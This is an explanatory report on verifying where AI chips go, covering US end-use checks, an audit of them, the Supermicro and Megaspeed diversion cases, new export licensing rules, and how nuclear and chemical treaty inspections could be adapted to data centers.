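The officer needs the host government's consent as well as the buyer's, because international law does not let one state carry out enforcement on another's territory without consent. The host government can therefore block a visit that the buyer would have accepted. Most countries cooperate routinely, but China has a more formal process. In 2004, the US Commerce Department and China's Ministry of Commerce exchanged letters that set terms for end-use visits. BIS sends its request to the ministry, which arranges the visit and sends its own officials along. As a result, BIS cannot surprise a Chinese buyer, and the ministry can delay a visit by not scheduling it.

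BIS responded to such delays in a memorandum of 7 October 2022. If a host government has prevented a check for 60 days after the request, BIS starts adding the buyer to its Unverified List. Companies on that list cannot receive goods under license exceptions, and they must sign a statement about end use before they receive controlled goods that need no license. After another 60 days without a check, BIS starts moving the buyer to the Entity List. Exporters need a license to supply companies on that list, and BIS usually refuses it. The policy punishes the company for its government's conduct, on the theory that the company will then press its government to cooperate.

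The policy seems to have worked at first. In December 2022 BIS took about two dozen Chinese companies off the Unverified List because officers had been able to check them, and it moved nine Russian companies to the Entity List because Russia had not allowed checks. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General counted 62 verifications for China and Hong Kong in fiscal year 2022 and 238 in fiscal year 2023, which began six days before the memorandum. But China also lifted its pandemic travel restrictions that winter, so the policy may not be the only reason verifications increased.

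The threat works on a company that has a business to lose. A large Chinese manufacturer that depends on American parts will ask its ministry to schedule the visit. A front company set up to receive one order of servers and ship them on doesn't need to buy anything else, and its owners can register another company in a few days.

### What the Inspector General found

Those 238 checks in 2023 were the highest total in the five fiscal years that the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General reviewed. From October 2019 through September 2024, BIS approved 642 post-shipment verifications for China and Hong Kong, out of about 9.35 million exports, or one for every 14,600 exports. The audit's figure of less than 1 percent is true but makes the checks sound far more common than they were. But the export total appears to include goods of every kind, most of which nobody would want to check.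 The share for controlled chips may be much higher, though the audit gives no separate figure for them.

Of the 642 verifications, 99 were still open in BIS's case system when the auditors looked. Officers had never carried out 23 of the 99. They had carried out most of the other 76, but the specialists had not rated the results and sent them to a supervisor. Half of the 76 had been open for more than a year, and eight for at least two years. In 13 cases with a bad result, the specialists had not put the Chinese parties on the watch list, and in five cases they had not opened the lead that the guidance requires.

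BIS appears to have missed these checks unintentionally. Its case system cannot alert officials to an overdue verification, so supervisors would have had to open each record by hand to find one, and management learned about the backlog from the auditors. BIS has since flagged the buyers whose checks it missed. It has also put the parties in the 13 cases on the watch list, opened leads on them, or done both. It accepted the auditors' two recommendations, on monitoring checks from approval to closure. It objected to the finding that it had not done enough to enforce the controls, arguing that end-use checks are only one part of its enforcement work, and it blamed the previous administration for the weaknesses.

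The backlog probably did not hide a large chip diversion. The goods that the 23 missed checks would have covered were worth $1.75 million in total, about the price of four of the servers that Malaysian customs seized in October 2026. The types of goods are unknown because BIS had the audit's public version redacted.

A more serious limitation is that the audit covers exports to China and Hong Kong but not BIS's checks in Southeast Asia. When smugglers take accelerators to China through Malaysia, the export papers name a buyer in Malaysia, so the check that could expose them has to take place there. The same auditors found, in a May 2026 audit of the controls on Russia and Belarus, that BIS had no detailed written procedures for end-use checks and did not consistently enforce the follow-up, so the weakness is unlikely to be confined to China.

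### The replicas in the Supermicro case

The two best-documented sets of visits to chip buyers were to companies in Southeast Asia. The first led to criminal charges in New York in March 2026, separate from the Taiwanese case over Supermicro servers. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* names the defendants as Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of Supermicro, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a general manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. Prosecutors allege that the three arranged for a Southeast Asian company, identified only as Company-1, to buy about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that huge quantities of them went on to China. At the price Taiwanese prosecutors gave for similar machines, $2.5 billion would buy about 8,000 servers.

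According to the prosecutors, the conspirators filled rented storage with thousands of non-working replica servers, labeled to pass for servers that were already in China. In August 2025, Supermicro's auditors inspected a warehouse that held some of these replicas. The prosecutors say that Sun and another broker later prepared some of the same replicas for a Commerce Department inspection.

*How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*, a summary of the indictment, dates that second inspection to December 2025 and identifies it as a post-shipment verification. According to the summary, Supermicro's compliance staff put shipments on hold and began audits as Company-1's orders grew. That was the right reaction to a customer buying more than it seemed able to use. Liaw and Chang allegedly got the holds lifted. Chang also allegedly worked with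 Company-1's executives to control what the auditors could access, arranged for a "friendly" auditor, and helped produce false leases to suggest that the customer had enough data center space.

These are allegations, and Sun is the only one of the three defendants who has admitted guilt. Sun's plea does not prove the case against the other two. *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (Freifeld, 2026) reported that Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 and that a court filing made the plea public the next day. The four counts cover conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods out of the United States, defraud the country and obstruct justice, according to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026).

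Liaw denies the charges, according to *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026). The court has moved his trial from November 2026 to March 2027 (Patel, 2026, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*). Chang was a fugitive when the prosecutors announced the charges. Supermicro is not a defendant. It put its two employees on leave, ended its relationship with Sun and said that the alleged conduct broke its policies, according to eWeek's *Super Micro Execs Charged in $2.5B Scheme to Ship Nvidia AI Servers*. Its chief executive has said that the three deceived the company too.

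The Department of Justice does not report what the Commerce officers concluded in December. It draws on surveillance footage to describe how the replicas got there, and on encrypted messages between the participants to describe the wider scheme. Nothing in the announcement suggests that either visit exposed the replicas by itself. If the allegations are right, the August audit was worse than no audit, because it gave Supermicro a reason to believe the servers were still in Southeast Asia.

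### The chips that Megaspeed had in storage

Visitors to Megaspeed have not accounted for all of its machines, though nobody has publicly accused the company of showing them fake ones. Megaspeed is a Singapore cloud company that grew out of a Chinese gaming business and quickly became Nvidia's largest buyer in Southeast Asia, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling*. American officials became suspicious when they compared the number of chips it had imported with the capacity of its known data centers.

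Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, worth at least $4.6 billion, between its launch in 2023 and November 2025, according to Malaysian and Indonesian customs records. More than half were Blackwell chips. Nvidia's teams saw only a few thousand of these when they visited Megaspeed's data centers, according to Bloomberg reporting carried by MEXC. An Nvidia official said that Nvidia had also inspected separate warehouses and confirmed that the hardware had not gone to China, but would not say whether the amount in the warehouses matched the amount not seen at the data centers.

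In mid-November 2025, Nvidia said its visits had confirmed that the GPUs its partners shipped to Megaspeed were "where they are supposed to be", according to Crypto News Navigator. But the Nvidia catalog that Epoch AI used in its smuggling estimate leaves about 50,000 chips unaccounted for. They would be worth about $1.7 billion at the average value in the customs records.

The warehouse explanation could be true. Chips often arrive before a new data center has enough power or cooling, and a company that expects shortages may buy early. But most of the Blackwell chips had been in the region for more than six months by the time of the report, and chips lose value while they sit in boxes. Nvidia's statement also covers only what its partners shipped to Megaspeed, which may be less than the customs records show. A published count of the chips in the warehouses would have resolved most of these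 doubts.

The American government made a visit too, according to a joint statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026). Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents and Singaporean law enforcement officials made an on-site check at Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang.

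The statement does not mention a hardware count. Singaporean officials took part, so the check probably took place in Singapore, where Megaspeed has its headquarters. According to customs records, however, the chips were in Malaysia and Indonesia. The agents may have come to conduct an interview and look at the company's files. They would have needed the cooperation of the Malaysian and Indonesian governments to see the chips.

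The customs records also show another batch of Blackwell chips arriving in November 2025, five months after Nvidia put Megaspeed on the list. The batch may have come from an earlier order or from a reseller that did not follow Nvidia's list. A customer can thus still receive a seller's hardware after the seller stops selling to it, and the seller may have lost its best reason to be let in for another visit.

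The Justice Department took the lead in the criminal investigation after the June check. Commerce's own inquiry was the subject of a dispute in November 2026. Commerce had halted it after Nvidia's lawyer intervened, according to *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) reports no known charges against Nvidia or Megaspeed as of 11 November. Thairath Online reports that Megaspeed has denied all the allegations, that Singapore is examining whether the company broke local law, and that Malaysia is monitoring its compliance.

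The places that Nvidia visited are changing. Tom's Hardware reports in *Bain Capital's data center unit removes disgraced tenant* that Bridge Data Centers, which the investment firm Bain Capital owns, ended Megaspeed's contract at a Malaysian site and gave its 68.4 megawatts of capacity to another customer. Any machines that Megaspeed ran there have presumably moved, so an inspector could no longer check Nvidia's catalog against the racks.

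The power figure is useful evidence because it limits how many chips could run. If a server with eight accelerators draws ten kilowatts, 68.4 megawatts could run at most about 55,000 chips, even if none of the power went to cooling. That is two-fifths of the number Megaspeed imported. The company had other sites, but an investigator could do the same calculation for each of them from contracts and electricity bills, without physical access to the machines.

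### What would have settled each case

The replicas in the Supermicro case did not work, so an officer who had a few crates opened and the machines switched on would have discovered the deception within an hour or so. If the warehouse lacked the power for that, the officer could have removed a machine's cover and looked for the accelerators. If nearly everything in the building was fake, checking one or two crates chosen by the officer would have been enough. When most of the stock is genuine, the officer has to open many more crates, and the number can be calculated with a sampling formula.

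A list of serial numbers from Supermicro would have helped much less by itself. The replicas carried labels meant to pass a check against such a list, so the officer would have found matching numbers. The list becomes valuable when the officer compares it with serial numbers read electronically from the machines.

Surprise would have helped in December, since the prosecutors describe people preparing the replicas just before the inspection. It might have made no difference in August if the replicas were already in the warehouse. Surprise is also the hardest of these conditions for BIS to arrange, because the buyer has to open the door and the host government has to agree. The most realistic way to arrange it is a joint visit with local police, like the one to Megaspeed in Singapore, if the police have their own legal grounds to enter. Without the police, an officer who has to announce the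 visit can still refuse to say in advance which machines will be tested.

For Megaspeed, serial numbers matter most. Nvidia and the server makers should know which units they shipped, and an inspector with that list could mark each unit as found or missing. The inspector would also need to visit the data centers and warehouses on the same day, or at least seal each site after counting its servers. Otherwise the company could move servers between sites and show them twice. The inspector would also need to have some of the stored machines switched on, since the Supermicro case suggests that counting boxes proves very little.

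Even a perfect visit shows only what was there that day. Tom's Hardware's article on Megaspeed mentions smuggling schemes in which people removed the accelerators from the servers after an inspection. A second visit some months later, using the same list, would catch this if the buyer could not predict its date.

The seller can do much of this more easily than the government. Its technicians already visit large customers and have the tools to read the chips, and customers depend on the seller for repairs and future deliveries. The sales contract can give the seller the right to return without notice, and the host government has less reason to object to a seller's technician than to an American official.

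But a seller that finds a problem could lose a customer worth billions of dollars and face questions about what its own managers knew. In the Supermicro case, which is extreme, a manager who wanted the sale to go through allegedly helped choose the auditor. Nvidia's silence on the warehouse totals is much less serious, but outsiders can't check its conclusion without those numbers. As with seized chips, the seller should therefore take part, but somebody with no stake in the sale should choose the machines and write the report.

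### Testing before export

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already requires that kind of independence before the chips leave the country. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January, ended the near-automatic refusal of licenses to sell Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips to China. BIS now reviews applications case by case if the exporter meets a list of conditions. One condition is that a testing laboratory must review every shipment while it is still in the United States.

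The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and no financial stake in the exporter, the buyer or anyone else in the deal. It chooses a representative sample from the batch and measures the chips' processing performance, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and the speed of their connections to other chips. It then certifies that these are no higher than the figures in the license application, and the exporter sends the certificate to BIS before shipping. The more lenient policy applies only to exports from the United States, so chips made in Taiwan have to go to the United States first.

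The laboratory has the best access of anyone in the export system. It has the chips in its own building, can run them for as long as the test requires, and needs no permission from a foreign government. But the test only checks whether the chip is as powerful as the exporter said, and the rule does not require the laboratory to record which chips it saw. The exporter must describe the physical security of the Chinese data center, but none of the certifications it has to provide gives BIS a right to enter the site later.

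A record of chip identities would be more useful now than before the rule, because an H200 in a Chinese university may now be there lawfully. As with the older A100s, an investigator needs the chip's identity to tell whether it was smuggled. If each shipment came with a complete list of identities, which the laboratory could check against its sample, BIS could tell without relying on the maker's sales records. The list would have to cover every chip, because one missing from a list of only the sampled chips could still have been part of the same lawful shipment. It would cost little to produce while the chips are already in a laboratory or waiting outside it.

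### Licenses for five more countries

The second new rule applies to the countries where the visits went wrong. On 19 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) introduced a license requirement for advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which it describes as having a higher than normal risk of diversion. Buyers headquartered in the United States, or with an American parent company, are exempt if the exporter reports the sale.

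A license application tells BIS who the buyer is and how the chips will be used while it can still block the export. BIS can send an officer to inspect the data center before deciding, and it can make later visits a condition of the license. With an order like Company-1's, an officer could have asked to see a building with enough power for 8,000 servers before the first one shipped. An officer at the address probably would have noticed that the leases were false, which someone reading the file in Washington might have missed.

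The rule's summary covers licenses, reports and the checks that companies must make on their customers, but it does not mention inspections. How much access the rule produces will therefore depend on the conditions that BIS writes into individual licenses and on how many officers it has to enforce them. The audit gives little reason for optimism about enforcement, because BIS could not keep track of 642 checks over five years and the new rule could produce many more buyers to check.

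The same rule can be broken in a way that an officer cannot detect by inspecting hardware. Exporters now also need a license if they know that a data center anywhere will provide a large amount of computing power to companies with headquarters in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, a score that combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it works on. About 760 H200s would reach it. Data centers that already provide this much have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a license. Even if an inspector at such a site found every chip in its rack, working and with the right serial number, they would still need the customer records to know whether the operator was following the rule.

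Host governments may become more willing to allow visits. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says the Commerce Department will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, new license requirements or a lower status in the American export control system. Like the 2022 policy, this approach penalizes one party for another's conduct, but here it penalizes governments for what their companies do. Malaysia and Singapore have far more to lose than a front company does. A government in that position could offer BIS joint inspections with its own police, which would give American officers a lawful way into the warehouses as well as the head office.

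## Inspection rights under an AI agreement

Every visit described so far needed permission from the buyer, and usually from the host government too. A treaty could make that access mandatory. States have accepted foreign inspectors at nuclear plants, chemical plants and missile bases, and researchers have proposed similar inspection rights for data centers. No AI agreement includes such rights yet, so the evidence on how they would work comes from older treaties.

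A treaty could also give China a reason to care about smuggled servers, which are legal to sell there today. If China had promised to declare all its AI chips, an undeclared server would put it in breach, no matter who had brought the server into the country.

### What a treaty could let inspectors do

First, each state would list its data centers and the chips in them. Inspectors would then visit these declared sites to check the lists.

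The first count would have to cover chips that smugglers have already delivered. If Chinese operators declared them, Nvidia could look up who first bought each one, which would threaten the operators' suppliers, so many operators would leave chips off the list. Negotiators could offer an amnesty, under which declared chips stay where they are and nobody asks how they got there. This would make the list more complete but prevent much of the tracing. An amnesty makes sense if the aim is to limit future AI development, but much less sense if it is to enforce export rules.

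A full list would also show how many chips are missing. The makers know how many they have sold, so inspectors could subtract the chips that states have declared and those they have shown were destroyed. Nuclear inspectors keep similar accounts of uranium and plutonium. The count of missing chips would be far better than today's estimates, but it would not show where those chips are.

After the first count, inspectors could return at short notice to check that the listed chips are still there. Between visits, cameras or resident inspectors could watch what enters and leaves. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) points out that START I, the 1991 treaty on American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons, allowed continuous monitoring of specific facilities. Unlike a ballistic missile, an accelerator fits in a backpack, so guards at a data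 center would have to search bags as well as trucks.

All of this happens at sites the state has declared. To give inspectors access to undeclared sites, a treaty needs to allow challenge inspections. In a challenge inspection, another party requests a short-notice visit to a site where it suspects a breach, whether or not the site is declared.

### How regular visits have worked

New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons from February 2011, allowed each side 18 inspections a year. The Bureau of Arms Control, Verification and Compliance's *New START Treaty Implementation Update* (2012) explains that ten could go to sites with deployed weapons and eight to sites with only non-deployed ones. Inspectors followed set procedures, such as counting the warheads on a chosen missile. Both sides used this right heavily. By October of the treaty's second year, the United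 States had carried out 14 of its 18 inspections and Russia 12, according to *New START Treaty Inspection Activities Treaty Year Two*.

New START allowed 18 inspections a year at 35 Russian sites, or 0.51 per site, compared with 0.4 under START I, which allowed 28 a year at 70 sites. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation quotes Admiral Mullen's view that New START provided almost twice as many inspections per facility. The ratio reaches two only if each New START inspection at a deployed site counts as two because it combined checks that had previously taken two visits. Data center inspectors could likewise check the list, look for extra chips and examine hardware for tampering in one trip.

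The visits stopped when the COVID-19 pandemic began and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation during its invasion of Ukraine, and the treaty expired in February 2026. Two rivals can thus lose their inspection rights when they most want information about each other.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that checks civilian nuclear programs, reports that in 2024 it carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field, at over 1,300 facilities and other locations. Most of this work concerns declared material. States that have adopted an Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement, also grant complementary access, which lets inspectors visit further places to look for undeclared activity. According to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), 144 states had such a protocol in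 force at the end of June 2025.

Inspectors must normally give 24 hours' notice for complementary access. The notice can be as short as two hours for inspections at declared nuclear sites, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023). The model protocol also bars inspectors from checking the additional information "mechanistically or systematically", so they can't tour a country's mines and workshops in turn.

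In 2019 and 2020, inspectors used complementary access at three undeclared locations in Iran (IAEA, 2025). Iran delayed two of the visits for months, but the inspectors still found man-made uranium particles at all three locations. In June 2025, the head of the IAEA told its board that the agency had been seeking an explanation for the particles ever since. A server leaves no such residue, so if its owner moves it before inspectors arrive, they will find only an empty rack.

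Iran stopped applying the protocol in February 2021, and inspectors lost further access after Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. By that November, the director general of the IAEA (2025) reported that inspectors had visited almost all the undamaged facilities in Tehran but none of the bombed ones.

### The challenge inspection that nobody requested

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, gives its members the strongest right of entry in any of these treaties. Any member state can demand an inspection of any place in another member's territory, but the treaty's own inspectorate cannot (*The CWC challenge inspection scheme*). The accused state has no right to refuse. Only the treaty's Executive Council can stop a request, by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours that it is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty's scope (Bertha, 2021,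 *The Verification Regime within and outside the Chemical Weapons Convention*).

The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* sets out the timetable. The table shows the deadlines at an undeclared site if the inspectors arrive as early as the rules allow.

| Hours after notice | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The host learns which site the inspectors want to see |
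| 12 | The inspectors reach the point of entry |
| 24 | The host starts recording vehicles that leave the site |
| 48 | The host delivers the inspectors to the perimeter |
| 120 | The host lets them inside |

The last interval is so long because the host can dispute the perimeter's location for up to 72 hours after the inspectors reach the site. There is much less to dispute at declared sites, where the host must bring the inspectors to the perimeter within 24 hours of their arrival in the country. At most of these sites, the host must let them in after a briefing of no more than three hours.

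Five days is tolerable for a chemical plant, which is difficult to dismantle and may leave traces in the soil, but it is far too long for servers. If two technicians can remove a server in half an hour, twenty pairs could remove 960 servers, or 7,680 accelerators, in the first 24 hours, before anyone had to log departing vehicles. For the next day, the host may keep the log itself. Once the inspectors reach the perimeter, they can check departing trucks, but the annex exempts private cars and people leaving on foot. A treaty on chips would need to require exit records from the moment the host receives the notice and extend the searches to cars and bags.

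The host's own laws may also limit access. The annex requires the host to allow as much access as it can, taking into account its constitutional rules on property and searches. Under the US Code of Federal Regulations (2011), a private owner can withhold consent to a challenge inspection, and BIS then helps the Justice Department seek a criminal warrant. An American cloud company could likewise withhold consent if Chinese officials asked to see one of its buildings, and the US government would have to explain the delay.

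When Bertha wrote in 2021, no state had ever requested a challenge inspection, even when it suspected a violation, although the inspectorate had rehearsed them many times. In April 2018, for example, the United States and its allies struck sites linked to Syria's chemical weapons program. Greengarden's *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020) discusses the disarmament specialist Paul Walker's question of why a government with such specific intelligence about the sites had not sent inspectors first.

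Bertha argues that states haven't requested a challenge inspection because they see it as a last resort, and that disuse has made it harder to use. The first challenge inspection would attract enormous attention, and if the inspectors found nothing conclusive, the mechanism could lose its power to deter. In Syria, governments instead set up special investigations outside the convention's procedures.

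A request can also expose the requesting state's sources. The state has to submit the information that raised its concern, and BIS rules require the notice to an American owner to include the evidence or reasons for the request. If the tip came from one of a data center's forty technicians, management could probably work out which one. A chip treaty could let the inspectorate examine the evidence confidentially and tell the host only the address and the suspected breach.

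Using challenge inspections regularly would help more than any change to the agreement's wording. If each side had a small yearly quota and used it as routinely as the United States and Russia used their New START inspections, a request would no longer amount to a public accusation. Inspectors would sometimes find nothing, which is to be expected even in a good system.

### What the AI proposals would have inspectors check

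Baker's proposal is the closest to nuclear accounting. Baker assumes that states must report the location and identity of every advanced AI chip, and gives inspectors separate methods for finding chips that have left a declared site, unlisted chips at the site, and altered chips. Baker presents this as proof that familiar methods could work, without recommending it as policy. The inspection burden looks manageable by nuclear standards. In 2023, Baker estimated that the world had between 100 and 1,000 large data centers, while the IAEA was carrying out about 2,900 field inspections a year.

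Wasil and colleagues would have inspectors catalog chip identifiers, look for signs of tampering, read activity logs to see what the chips had been used for, and examine records of large training runs. The chips would have to keep reliable logs, and the paper lists doctored logs as a way to cheat.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) emphasizes tracking chips from the factory onward. Fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced chips, so inspectors could register each one before it enters the supply chain. States would then gather their chips in a few buildings with cameras and guarded exits. Scher and Thiergart think inspections and counts could begin within a year, given the political will, but they warn that there are already millions of AI chips that nobody has tracked centrally.

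*Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 report by Harack, Trager and colleagues from an Oxford research group, sets the more difficult goal of letting states verify rules about what data centers compute, even when the work is secret. This would require special verification hardware in the data centers and a jointly trusted facility that can check sensitive computations without revealing them. The report estimates that states can't verify such rules today but could after five years of serious effort.

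*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), the most recent of the five proposals, rates 20 mechanisms by how close they are to use. Physical inspection is in the top category, "currently deployable", while tools to measure or restrict a chip's computations still need years of research. Ansari objects that inspection takes a lot of labor and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Cameras and guarded exits would partly address these problems but would make the regime more intrusive.

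Much of the disagreement arises because the proposals are meant to verify different things. Verifying an agreement that limits where chips may be located requires only counting and identifying them, which inspectors could do with existing tools, and this is enough for finding diverted chips. Verifying limits on how chips may be used requires most of the hardware that Harack and colleagues describe.

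A more awkward difference is that AI training may not need large sites. Baker's cost estimate is for large data centers, but Harack and colleagues assume that developers will soon be able to train a model across many scattered sites with little loss of efficiency, and Scher and Thiergart also worry about this. If a few thousand chips in an office basement can contribute to a forbidden training run, inspectors have to cover sites that small too, and the comparison with 2,900 nuclear inspections is no longer reassuring.

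The proposals also differ on where challenge inspections could take place. Baker would allow them at any location. Wasil and colleagues mention them as a form of visit to declared data centers, which would leave out the undeclared buildings where diverted chips are most likely to be.

### A visit to a working data center

The operator of a declared data center with, say, 20,000 accelerators in 2,500 servers would have to file a list of them before learning the date of the visit, giving each accelerator's model, identity, server and rack. The list would also need to cover spares, boxed units and chips away for repair, because the operator could otherwise claim that any missing chip was in one of those groups. Baker suggests requiring every chip that arrives at a site to stay for a minimum period, so the operator can't keep claiming that the chips inspectors want to see have just left.

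On arrival, the inspectors would choose what to examine, partly at random, and the sampling formula would determine how many items they check. They could pick a chip's identity from the list and ask to see that chip, which would show whether declared chips are missing. They could also pick a rack and look up every chip in it, which would reveal chips that should not be there. Only the second method finds diverted chips hidden among lawful ones. Other inspectors would watch the exits of rooms the team had not yet checked and compare the building with its floor plan to look for undeclared rooms.

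The servers chosen for inspection will be busy. If they are answering chatbot users, the operator can redirect the requests to other machines in minutes. A training run is harder to interrupt because thousands of accelerators work in step, and losing one server may halt them all. The operator would save a checkpoint, a snapshot of the partly trained model, and either restart the run on spare servers or wait for the inspection to end. Baker's cost estimate cautiously assumes that examining one chip puts 100 chips out of use for a day. Someone could swap hardware while the operator clears work from the servers, so an inspector should seal the rack or stand beside it from the moment the team chooses it.

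For the powered check, the host's technicians disconnect the server from the network and from any storage that holds models or customer data. They cut the power, which clears the accelerators' memory, and restart the server from a drive that both sides have examined. The inspectors' program sends each accelerator a new random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key that the maker built in. The inspectors compare the signature with the maker's records. The host can't reuse an old signature because the number is new, or get one from a chip in another building because the network is off. A short timed calculation then confirms that the accelerator is as fast as a chip of its type should be.

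Nvidia's H100 has a key of this kind, though Scher and Thiergart doubt that it would withstand an attack by a determined state. If a chip has no key, or the reading looks wrong, the inspectors would have to open the server and examine the chip.

Before leaving, inspectors could put numbered, tamper-evident seals on the servers they had checked. A later team would then only need to check that the seals were intact, not repeat the test. The IAEA was verifying about 25,000 seals a year around 2019, according to Baker. However, servers need repairs more often than sealed drums of uranium do, and a technician has to break the seal to open the case. Because an operator could use a repair to swap a chip, it would have to log each broken seal and keep the replaced part for the next visit.

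The host will worry about its secrets, so managed access rules let inspectors check what they need while the host shields everything unrelated. The chemical weapons annex already allows a host to cover equipment, log off computers, turn off displays and admit only individual inspectors to certain areas. In a data center, the most valuable secret is usually a model's weights. The host can keep these on storage that the inspectors never connect to, and can cover customers' names on the racks. The inspectors would leave with a list of chip identities and test results, but no copy of anything the chips had been processing.

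The inspectors' own equipment is a harder problem, because the host will fear that the drive carries spying software and the inspectors will fear that the host has altered it to give false answers. One solution is for the inspectors to bring several identical drives. The host picks one to take apart, and the inspectors use another, which then stays on site in a box that both sides have sealed.

Even a perfect procedure would reveal the number and type of chips at the site, which may be secret if the site belongs to an army or an intelligence agency. Harack and colleagues see this conflict between openness and security as the central political challenge for some agreements. Baker's history is more encouraging, because the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

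### Could the chips report their own location?

Many of these visits would be unnecessary if inspectors could verify a chip's location remotely. The usual proposal relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it and sends it back, and the server times the exchange. Light travels 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore within four milliseconds must be within 600 kilometers of it, and so outside China. A slow reply is much weaker evidence of location, because network congestion can delay a reply from a nearby chip.

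This would be much cheaper than sending people. Ansari cites an estimate by Brass and Aarne that several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. They could check every chip every day, revealing only its rough position, without a foreign inspector entering the building. A chip that left Malaysia on Monday might miss its check on Tuesday, while a visiting officer might not notice for a year. Inspectors could then use the sales records to identify the buyer, who would have to explain why the chip missed its check.

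The Chip Security Act, introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would require location checks on controlled chips before export, starting within 180 days of becoming law. In December 2025 Nvidia described software that estimates a chip's location from how long the chip takes to reply to Nvidia's servers. The software is useful to an honest cloud company that wants to keep track of its machines, but customers choose whether to install it, so a smuggler can leave it off.

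A legal requirement would fix this for new chips, but not for those that smugglers have already delivered. The holders of those chips have good reason not to install new software, and they can keep the machines off the public internet. Their chips would then send no signal, but neither would chips that had broken down, been scrapped or ended up behind a strict firewall. Inspectors would have to visit to tell these cases apart, and they could do that only if they knew where to go.

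A state could also attack the check itself. If engineers extract a chip's secret key, another device can use it to answer from the approved location, with the right timing, while the real chip works elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart consider existing chips probably insecure against a capable state and expect better protected ones to take at least two years. An inspector in the building could discover the fraud by asking to see the chip that was supposedly replying. Buyers may also resist the feature. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected back doors in its H20 chip.

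Remote checks could replace most routine visits for new chips whose owners follow the rules, freeing inspectors to pursue chips that don't respond. The checks offer little help with the hundreds of thousands of smuggled chips that may already be running in China.

### Chips that nobody has declared

Routine inspections cover declared sites, and anyone holding diverted chips has reason not to declare where they are. Inspectors on a routine visit could find diverted chips only if the holder had mixed them into a declared site. An operator might well do this, because the site already has power, cooling, a fast network and trained staff, and a thousand extra accelerators among 20,000 lawful ones would attract little attention. But the operator would do it only while it thought inspectors were unlikely to look up every chip in a rack. After the first operator was caught, others would move their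 diverted chips elsewhere.

Forcing that move may be the main benefit of routine visits, because it makes the violation harder to carry out and to hide. A separate site needs its own power supply, cooling and network, and more people have to know about it. Satellite images could also reveal it, or an electricity company could notice it. Scher and Thiergart suggest that looking for secret data centers may work for sites above 50,000 chips. At ten kilowatts for each server of eight, that many chips would draw more than 60 megawatts, which is difficult to hide. Five thousand chips would draw about six megawatts, no more than an ordinary factory. Scher and Thiergart conclude that an agreement should not depend mainly on searching for hidden data centers.

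Nuclear inspections originally concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Iraq came close to building a weapon while under inspection, which led governments to adopt the Additional Protocol and give inspectors wider powers. Even with those powers, the IAEA has rarely found a secret site by itself. Baker looked at the four countries where the IAEA investigated what turned out to be undeclared facilities. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, it acted mainly or entirely on tips from intelligence agencies. In Iraq, it used special powers from the Security Council after the Gulf War.

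Inspectors looking for chips would probably depend even more on tips from governments or insiders. Uranium enrichment scatters particles that a laboratory can identify, and Baker sees no obvious equivalent for AI. The chemical weapons annex lets inspectors waiting outside a site take air and soil samples. Inspectors outside a data center could measure heat and perhaps power use, which would suggest how much computing was happening but not whose chips were being used.

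### What a refusal shows

A host that wants to keep inspectors out can usually delay them instead of openly refusing. It can dispute the perimeter, cite a safety problem, or wait for a court to rule on the owner's objection. A week's delay is nearly as effective as a refusal if trucks can remove the chips in a day.

If the treaty makes access compulsory, a host that refuses inspectors has broken it, whatever is in the building. The host has also shown that it would rather accept the consequences than let inspectors see the site. But its reason for refusing could be diverted chips, a military project, a trade secret or a quarrel with the state that requested the inspection. Inspectors also do not learn how many chips are there or which ones they are, so they cannot begin a trace.

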